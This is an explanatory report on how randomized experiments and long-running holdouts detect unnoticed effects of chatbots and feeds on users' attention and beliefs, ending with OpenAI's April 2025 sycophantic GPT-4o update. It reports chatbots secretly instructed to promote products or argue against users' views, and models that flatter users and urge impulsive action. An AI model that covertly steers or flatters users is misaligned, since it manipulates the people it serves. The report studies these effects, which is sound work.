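# Measuring unnoticed effects of chatbots on user attention and autonomy

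## What an unnoticed effect is and how an experiment can find one

A chatbot has an unnoticed effect when it changes what a person looks at, believes, wants or chooses, and the person either does not notice the change or attributes it to something else. "Chatbot" here means any AI system that people use through conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, companions and coding agents. Researchers study these effects mainly with randomized experiments, because the people affected cannot reliably report them.

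An early example is *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were in favour and others against. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six, picked at random. Participants then judged the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, either by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person or by pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The advice shifted their judgments, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it.

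That 80% is limited evidence of an unnoticed effect, because many of these people were presumably right: advice that agrees with what someone already thinks changes nothing. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. Participants were randomly assigned an answer to read, so the groups should have held much the same views beforehand, and their reports of what they would have thought without advice should roughly match. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to report that they would have favoured it anyway, which suggests that they had taken the assigned opinion for their own. Where participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, this gap was at least as large as the gap in their actual judgments. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, later found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions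 about as much as an expert's did, though it had no effect on some kinds of decision.

### Missed influence, missed change and misattribution

The simplest kind of unnoticed effect occurs when a person does not realize that a system is steering them at all. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), some people chose a book with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles, while others used an ordinary search page. Of the chatbot users, 61.2% picked a promoted title, compared with 22.4% of the search users, yet only 22.3% of the chatbot users reported any bias. To establish that users missed an influence, researchers need a record of what the system was set up to do, proof that it shifted choices, and the users' own reports of what they noticed. These reports are not enough on their own, because a user who reports no bias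 may not have encountered any, and one who reports bias may be guessing. Researchers therefore also need a group that nobody steered, to measure how often people suspect bias where none exists.

A person can also know that a chatbot is arguing for something and still miss the change in their own view, because people are bad at comparing their current opinions with their earlier ones. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of their written answers. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had just stated. The trick changed only the record of their attitudes, but people's memories then shift toward the altered record. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants who had missed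 such a switch later misremembered their original answer in the direction of the falsified one for 68% of those statements. For unaltered statements, they gave a different answer only 19% of the time.

*Having pity on our victims to save ourselves* summarizes an explanation from the psychologist Ross. When people wonder whether their attitude has changed, they start from their present attitude and work backwards. They assume that people are fairly stable, so they overestimate their own consistency. Answers to the question "has using this chatbot changed your mind?" therefore mostly reflect that assumption. Researchers have to record people's views before they start using the chatbot, and they also need a comparison group that doesn't use it, because opinions drift for many reasons.

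The remaining possibility is misattribution, in which the person sees the new opinion or choice but names the wrong cause for it, often their own reflection. The trolley participants are an example, since many knew they had read ChatGPT's advice. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reactive Writers*. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had written a short opinion piece with an AI that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. In logs from 1,291 sessions, topics in the AI's suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of that link may come from the writers' influence on the suggestions, since the AI was continuing what they had already begun.

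Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, controlled the cause more tightly. They asked 120 people to estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside three simple algorithms: one accurate, one always biased to the right, and one noisy. The biased algorithm made people's own estimates more biased by as much as the accurate one made them more accurate. Participants nevertheless reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. They seem to have judged its influence by how good it was rather than by how much it had changed their estimates. To demonstrate misattribution, researchers must therefore assign the suspected cause at random and compare it with the causes that people name.

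People's awareness of an influence does not reliably rise and fall with its effect on them, so surveys of awareness cannot serve as even a rough gauge of that effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants in a financial decision task clearly noticed that an AI was tailoring its case to their personal circumstances, but their rankings still moved toward the AI's. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, one kind of just-in-time intervention made people comply less with the manipulation but did not measurably increase their reported awareness of it.

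### What the effects are effects on

Attention means how a person divides time, clicks, questions and considerations among topics and sources. Considerations are included because a chatbot can change what comes to mind without changing where anyone clicks. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments, with more than 2,500 participants, in which people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while a deliberately biased AI offered to finish their sentences. Their views moved almost half a point toward the AI's side on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, so reading them was apparently enough. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

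Autonomy here means governing one's choices by reasons and values one would endorse on reflection. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, but on any plausible reading, an unnoticed effect does not necessarily damage it. For example, Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm made people better at judging the dots by themselves, and few people would object to having learned that way.

Engagement is observable use, such as messages sent, time spent, return visits and approving ratings. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and researchers measure it by well-being, considered preferences or later outcomes. Because companies can log engagement by the second, they may treat it as a measure of welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this mistake to that of a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips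 when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's mathematical model, each item on a platform has some probability of triggering an impulse to continue. If it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the user's more reflective side decides whether to stay. Sessions grow longer when the content is worth more of the user's time, but also when the impulse is triggered more often. Researchers can't distinguish these two causes from session length alone, even in an experiment.

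### Random assignment and the choice of control group

If researchers compared heavy users of chatbots with people who never use them, a difference between the groups might come from the chatbots or from whatever made some people heavy users. Random assignment removes the second explanation. A computer randomly decides who gets the chatbot, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The people who don't get the chatbot form the control group, which researchers use to estimate what would have happened to the others without it.

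The effect an experiment measures depends on what the control group gets. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm users' views whether or not they merit it. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten decisions, drawn from a set of thirty that included investing money and sharing it with strangers, and stated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but compared with no chat, it still pulled people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot pulled them together less. If the researchers had compared only the two chatbots, they would have correctly found that more sycophancy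 leaves people closer to their initial leaning. But they might then have concluded that chatbots entrench people's views, which was false in this experiment. Of 249 researchers surveyed before seeing the results, 82.3% predicted the wrong direction.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of an outcome among people, and researchers use it as a common unit for effects measured on different scales. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured support for a universal basic income on a five-point scale, where one SD was roughly 1.4 points. Their chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of that policy whenever a conversation gave it the chance. It moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points.

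Even in a randomized experiment, researchers can bias the result by choosing which outcome to feature, whom to exclude and what to adjust for after they see the data. Analysts with the same data and question can reach opposite answers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI agents do so too, in line with the prior beliefs the experimenters assigned to them. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that AI assistance also cuts the time for trying another analysis from hours to seconds and by default leaves no record of the discarded ones. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data.

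The trolley experiment shows a limit of preregistration. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result. But the rule selects people after the treatment. If those who remember an argument for the sacrifice differ from those who remember one against it, the two groups are no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment.

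### Being assigned a treatment and receiving it

In ordinary use, many people in the treatment group are never exposed to the treatment. A chatbot secretly instructed to argue about basic income has few chances to do so with someone who asks it only for recipes. Comparing those who received the argument with those who did not doesn't solve this problem, because people who bring up economics differ from other users and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

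Researchers therefore begin with the intent-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, whoever received what. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide, works through an example. Of 200 people, 100 get an offer of treatment and 80 of them take it up. The average outcome is 50 in the group with the offer and 10 in the other, so the intent-to-treat effect is 40. If the 20 people who did not take up the offer were unaffected by it, the whole difference must come from the other 80%, and the effect on them is 40/0.8 = 50. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who receive the treatment because of their assignment. In general:

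complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ difference between the groups in the share who received the treatment

The division assumes that assignment affects the outcome only by changing whether people receive the treatment (the exclusion restriction), and that nobody would take the treatment only if assigned to go without it (monotonicity, or "no defiers").

In the basic-income experiment, assignment raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives a complier effect of about 0.067, and Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures. The exclusion restriction would fail if the secret instruction also affected answers that never mentioned basic income, because people counted as unreached would then have received some of the treatment. Receipt is also measured crudely,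 as yes or no, so someone who met one passing remark counts the same as someone who met six. The division increases the margin of error in the same proportion as the estimate, so a doubtful intent-to-treat effect yields an equally doubtful complier effect. The intent-to-treat effect is what a company would achieve across all its users by issuing such an instruction, while the complier effect is the effect on the users the instruction reaches.

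### How many people it takes

Whether an experiment can find an effect depends on its size and on the number of participants. Suppose that each of two groups has n people and that the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. By luck alone, the difference between the group averages will typically vary by √(2σ²/n), its standard error. Under the usual 5% two-sided test, researchers declare an effect only if the difference they observe lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time (80% "power"), the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives the formula in Spotify's *sample size*, a guide to product testing:

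n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here δ is the true effect in the outcome's own units, and d is the same effect in standard deviations. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give the rounded version, 16σ²/δ², as a rule of thumb that both universities and companies use. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| True effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
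| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.034 | about 13,600 |

Judged against this table, many published null results are weak evidence that there was no effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how people split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. With about 150 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 SD or more, nearly ten times the effect of the hidden political arguments. *AI Watchdog* had about 150 participants across five conditions, or about 30 in each. It could reliably detect a rise in awareness only if the rise was roughly 0.7 SD or more, so finding no measurable rise is weak evidence that awareness stayed flat.

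An experiment can be more precise than the simple rule predicts. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people at the end of their experiment, far fewer than 27,000, yet their standard error was 0.018 SD, less than half of what the formula gives for groups of that size. This is probably because they knew a good deal about each person beforehand and grouped similar people together before assigning them, which removes much of the ordinary variation between people from the comparison. Even so, 2.80 × 0.018 is about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the effect they found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an exact repeat of the experiment would miss it about half the time under a two-sided test.

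A user is even less able than a researcher to detect a small effect, because the user has no control group and a sample of one. Nobody can feel a shift of 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. An average shift that small may also come from a few people who changed a lot and many who did not change at all. Studies are therefore generally most likely to miss the effects that individuals are least likely to notice, and a null result from a small study provides almost no evidence about whether those effects exist.

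Small effects can still matter because so many people use the same few systems. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at one billion by 2026. Velez and colleagues translate their effect into about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the basic-income question, with a margin of error that includes zero, and note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. If a true shift of one point held across a billion people, ten million of them would answer differently. The total would move that far only if everyone were pushed in the same direction. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so its effects would partly cancel out, whereas a bias built into a widely used model would push its users the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (2025) argues on these grounds that modest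 biases should be taken seriously when billions of interactions repeat them.

An experiment may need to be long as well as large to find an effect. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgment saw the answer of an AI that leaned toward "sad". They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of the AI's answers, 50.7% in the first of six blocks with the AI, and 61.4% in the last. An experimenter who stopped after one block would have found almost no effect. Most product comparisons (A/B tests) run for days or weeks, so some companies also keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a feature long after everyone else has it.

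## Long-running holdouts in search advertising and feeds

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. They drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who agreed that companies care most about results over a quarter or a year and infer these from the shorter tests.

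### Building, keeping and reading a holdout

To build a holdout, a company randomly picks a small share of its users, usually 1% to 5% according to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, and withholds from them every new feature in some part of the product. Most companies still give them bug fixes and legally required changes. Analysts regularly compare these users with everyone else, and the difference is the combined effect of all the launches since the holdout began.

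The combined effect of several features can differ from the sum of their effects in separate tests, because features interact. Spotify reports that some of its changes did well in individual tests but together did harm over several months. However, Spotify sells testing software, and it doesn't name the features or report the size of the loss.

A long comparison can also measure what remains of an effect after novelty wears off. In a Pinterest test that Sigerson and colleagues cite, a badging feature raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, only about 28% of it is present on day 14. Because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting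 that fraction takes about 13 times as many people as detecting the full effect.

Holdouts detect changes in use much better than changes in belief. A 2% holdout on a service with ten million users contains 200,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.006 SD in anything the company logs for everyone. Beliefs have to be measured by survey, and if 4,000 people in each group respond, the smallest effect the company can reliably detect is about 0.06 SD, nearly twice the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that ranking changes seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to measure.

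A holdout also stops being useful after enough launches, because the old version differs so much from the current one that comparing them no longer informs decisions. The company then ends the holdout and selects a new group of users.

### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

In the early 2010s, Google's search-advertising team wanted to know whether the ads people see change how willing they are to click on ads later. The team called a fall in this willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why an ordinary A/B test could not answer the question, even if it ran for months.

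Suppose version A of the results page is the usual one and version B has more ads. B gets more clicks immediately, because there is more to click on. Over the following months, its users may also learn to skip ads. The A/B test measures both effects together, and the learned effect is often so small that seasonal swings in the immediate effect hide it. The team found it basically impossible to correct for those swings with statistical models, so they redesigned the experiment.

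Let Y(B, A) stand for the clicks of people who have had B for months and see A today, and likewise for the other combinations. The full difference then splits into two parts:

Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)]

The first bracket is the immediate effect, and the second is the effect of what users have learned. In a hypothetical example, users accustomed to A make 100 clicks per thousand searches on A and 110 on B, while users accustomed to B make 104 on B. The immediate effect is then +10 and the learned effect is −6. A short test would show about +10, but the long-term effect would be +4.

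A post-period is one way to isolate learning. Google stopped the B treatment after some months and gave both groups A. Any difference that remained, Y(B, A) − Y(A, A), had to come from what people had seen before. But analysts get no result until the treatment ends.

The cookie-cookie-day design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google told users apart by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser. One group of cookies got B every day. Each day Google also gave B, for that day only, to a new random group from a large pool that otherwise got A. Both groups saw B that day, so a difference in their clicking reflected their different histories. This comparison estimates the second bracket directly.

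Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve L(1 − e^(−kt)) fitted reasonably well, where L is the eventual change, t is time and k is a learning rate common to all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes the direction of the change to quality. Irrelevant ads and poor landing pages made people less inclined to click on later ads, while good ads and landing pages made them more inclined.

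Because of these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The team says this was good for both users and the business, whereas short tests might have led Google to show more ads.

The main technical weakness is the design's reliance on cookies. People who clear their cookies or switch devices get a mixture of treatments, and those whose cookies survive for three months may be unusual. The researchers respond that ad quality predicted the learning, which would be odd if the learning came from a quirk of long-lived cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn later adapted the design to member accounts. A further limitation for studying unnoticed effects is that clicks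 show that people learned to skip ads, but not whether they knew they had.

### Twitter's control group without a ranked timeline

When Twitter began to rank its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of its users worldwide. These users continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021, later published in PNAS) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a 4% sample of everyone else. The data came from April to August 2020, more than four years after the holdout began.

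They measured attention by reach, the share of a group that saw at least one tweet from a given set. An amplification of 0% means reach was equal in both groups, and 100% means the ranked timeline doubled it. Among 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

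When the researchers compared individual politicians, party made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. A party reaches many more users if the ranking shows each member to different people than if it shows them all to the same people. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues found the same tilt toward right-leaning accounts in data from after Twitter changed owners, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*.

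The percentages reflect how many posts people saw as well as which posts the ranking selected. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which people in Twitter's holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day, so nearly any political account would probably reach fewer of them. This difference in volume affects the comparison between parties less. The groups affected each other, because people in the holdout saw tweets that others had found through the ranked timeline and passed on. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the measured differences too small. Twitter also used the holdout to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment.

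Still, the study shows a shift in attention that no user could have measured alone. It did not test whether the shift changed anyone's politics.

In a later experiment, in 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or the chronological feed, as Bocconi University reports. Switching the ranked feed on moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, but according to Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, switching it off did not move them back. If effects persist like this, a company that forms its control group by taking a feature away from existing users can find no difference even though the feature changed them when it arrived. Twitter's control group avoided this problem because its members had never had the ranked timeline. The same problem could explain why an earlier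 study with Meta found no measurable effect on attitudes when it turned off Facebook's ranking during the 2020 election.

### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

For more than a year, Facebook tested a filter that let through only relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues' summary of Facebook's 2022 account, time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. They don't report the size of either effect, so the case shows only that the direction changed. The result resembles Google's in that people may pay more attention to notifications when most are worth opening, but Sigerson and colleagues do not test that explanation.

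Facebook also removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these people saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos, the pattern was reversed. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a holdout group.

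Most product changes do not reverse like this. The specialists at the workshop regarded reversals as rare, and thought that published work exaggerates them because they make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. But two months is short, and companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so long-running tests are not a representative sample. The exceptions also cluster in a few areas, notably content quality. A change that made a chatbot's answers more pleasing but less accurate would affect content quality, so a good result at two weeks would be weak evidence about its effect after a year.

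### When the system learns as well

Google's study was about how users learn. In a personalized feed, the recommender also learns from its users, so a brief change can have lasting effects even if the users stay the same.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When an assigned user was on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking formula gave the reminders a small bonus until one appeared, so each person got at most one boosted video.

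The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% across the whole treatment group. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

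The complier effect is far larger, a 93% rise in late-night use, but that percentage is misleadingly high. Luo and colleagues divide the compliers' increase by the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours. Compliers were by definition awake and watching, so the increase must have been smaller relative to their own usual habits.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their responses to the reminders revealed this preference, and the recommender adjusted. For the next eight weeks, their feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports, and a smaller share of books and news. The categories that gained most tended to be those the recommender already showed to fans of celebrity videos. Live-stream viewing, which this ranking formula did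 not control, did not change.

This evidence is consistent with the recommender having adapted, but does not prove that it did. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. Better matching within categories would explain that, but so would people liking the app more overall, which the researchers cannot fully rule out. Either way, the platform would have misjudged the campaign if it had counted only how many people saw the reminders.

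The same feedback undermines Google's method. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, separate two reasons why an effect changes over time: users learn about the change, and the system's personalization adapts. In a cookie-cookie-day comparison, people who have had B for months differ from the one-day group in their habits, but the system has also built its picture of them from their behaviour under B. Even if both groups get version B today, they see different recommendations. The comparison therefore measures

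effect of user learning + effect of changed personalization

and cannot tell how much comes from each. Munro and colleagues show that it gives a biased estimate of user learning for this reason, and they derive designs that intervene in the personalization as well. To see the idea, imagine that a platform gives some long-term B users the recommendations it would have made from an older record of their behaviour. If the effect disappears, it came from the feed. If it remains, something about the users has changed.

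A company that wants only the total effect of a launch can ignore the distinction between changes in the feed and changes in the person. The distinction matters a great deal for autonomy, because a person can get the old behaviour back by resetting a changed feed, but a reset won't undo changes in their habits or preferences. Many chatbots create the same ambiguity by storing memories of past conversations. Researchers could separate the two effects by clearing or freezing the chatbot's stored memories for some randomly chosen users at the end of a test.

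### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Since waiting a year is expensive, companies often predict the late outcome instead. A surrogate index is a formula for doing so. Analysts take past data in which they can see both people's early behaviour S (such as clicks and return visits in the first week) and their late outcome Y (such as whether they still use the product after six months). From these data they estimate h(S), the average late outcome of people with early behaviour S. Then they run a short experiment, calculate h(S) for every participant and compare the groups:

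predicted late effect = average h(S) in the treatment group − average h(S) in the control group

The simplest version uses an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity as a stand-in for activity in six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate indexes often perform no better.

The prediction is right only under strong conditions. The treatment must affect the late outcome entirely through the early behaviour in the formula, and the link between the two must be causal and the same in the new experiment as in the old data. For example, people with plenty of free time click more this week and still use the product in six months, but a treatment that makes other people click more won't necessarily keep them using it.

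Facebook's clickbait test shows how these conditions can fail. Active users tend to stay active, so an index based on the number of posts people saw would probably have predicted a long-term gain from the extra 0.4%, but activity fell. One specialist at the workshop described a subtler failure. If people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, a team that sends everyone a notification on day 7 will raise the early number without giving anyone a reason to stay.

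Using past experiments rather than ordinary usage data reduces the problem of free time, but few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. A treatment group may also contain more active people by chance, which makes its early and late results both look good. Across many experiments, the early and late results will then appear linked even if none of the treatments had any effect.

Estimates from surrogate indexes can also look more certain than they are. If early behaviour explains only 10% of the variation in the late outcome, the predicted values vary much less than the real ones, and the standard error is about a third of what it would be for the real outcome. That standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the prediction formula is wrong. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, researchers compared several non-experimental methods with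 the true long-term effects. The methods were often biased, and their estimates were sometimes in the wrong direction.

A chatbot might change its users' opinions without their noticing and without changing how often they return. An index that uses clicks and visits to predict later visits would correctly show no effect on visits but miss the change in opinions. To predict a late change in opinion, researchers would need long experiments that measured opinions at the start and end.

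### What a chatbot holdout would have to deal with

Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only to say that they may have a similar problem, arising from changes to the model or its standing instructions rather than to a ranking formula. The long tests they list come from search, social media, video, music and travel services. Several difficulties those services faced would be worse for chatbots.

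The most obvious is that people can get the same feature from a competitor. Suppose a company withholds a feature whose true effect is 0.034 SD, but 40% of the holdout uses an equivalent one elsewhere, with the same effect. Everyone in the treatment group has it, so the groups differ in exposure by only 60 percentage points:

observed effect = 0.034 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.020 SD

The required sample rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8, from roughly 13,600 people per group to 37,700. If the company knew that the figure was 40%, it could divide the result by 0.6, as in calculating a complier effect. It usually won't know, because it has no logs of its rivals' products and would have to ask.

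A related problem is that accounts don't always match people. If a family shares an account, the person who answers a survey may not be the person who had the conversations. If the company randomly assigns 5% of accounts to the holdout, someone whose work account is held out still has a 95% chance of having the feature on a separate home account. Assigning people rather than accounts would solve this, but only if the company can tell who is using each account.

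When a company updates its chatbot's model, it can keep the holdout group on the old one, but this costs money and leaves those people with a worse and possibly less safe product. Or it can update everyone's model and withhold only one element, such as memory or a style of answering. The second option is more practical, but the effect of memory may differ from one model to the next. If it does, the experiment measures the effect of a sequence of treatments, as in Twitter's case, and last year's result may not apply to the current model.

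Dropout can also bias long-running holdouts. People who miss a withheld feature are the most likely to leave, so after a year the remaining holdout may consist of those who cared least about it. The company can preserve the randomized comparison of messages sent by counting departed users as zero, but it cannot fill in their opinions. Short tests are biased too, because they contain more of the heaviest users and miss anyone who does not log in during the test. Luo and colleagues, for instance, sampled only people who were active on the first day of the campaign.

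User departures can bias the results of even a short test with unlimited participants. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a theoretical model. In each period, a user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations for that user and e is the user's loyalty. Both q and e can be either 3/4 or 1/4, which gives four types of user. If the four types arrive in equal numbers, loyal users with good recommendations eventually make up 56% of the people present, because they stay longest.

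Suppose a new algorithm raises quality for badly served users from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers it for well-served users from 0.75 to 0.70. In Ma's equations, a one-period test would show higher average quality and fewer departures, but the number of users would eventually settle about 3% lower. Loyal, well-served users would stay for an average of 13.3 periods instead of 16, and the longer stays of badly served users would not make up for the loss. The model is deliberately simple, and it counts users rather than measuring how they fare. But a larger sample would not correct the short test's error, because the test measures the users whom the old algorithm had retained.

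## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the gap between engagement and welfare

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the new version did well in a short A/B test. Four days later, the company was withdrawing it because it had made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and reporters later added employees' recollections. These sources document in unusual detail how a test measured what users liked but missed what was bad for them.

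### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this explanation an early assessment and gave no figures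 for the reward weights or the test results.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the users' positive signals and launched, which it later described as the wrong call.

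*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds accounts from OpenAI employees. The company had tested a handful of candidate versions, and the winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but then some people at the company had identified the problem before the launch, and the decision depended on which evidence to trust.

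Users complained almost at once. One mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, GG, which dated from late March. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public reaction therefore led OpenAI to restore a version that was also sycophantic, but less noticeably so.

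### Why the A/B test misled OpenAI

OpenAI's evaluation of the update was partly circular, because the company had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by how often it earned them. A good score was evidence that the training had worked, but not that the ratings were worth pursuing. A larger test would not have solved this problem, since it would only have measured the same ratings more precisely.

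The ratings also came too early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may like an encouraging answer and learn a year later that the plan was poor. By then the rating is already in the data, and the person may blame the job market rather than the advice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for chatbots that serve well-being, proposes judging them instead by delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress toward the user's goals.

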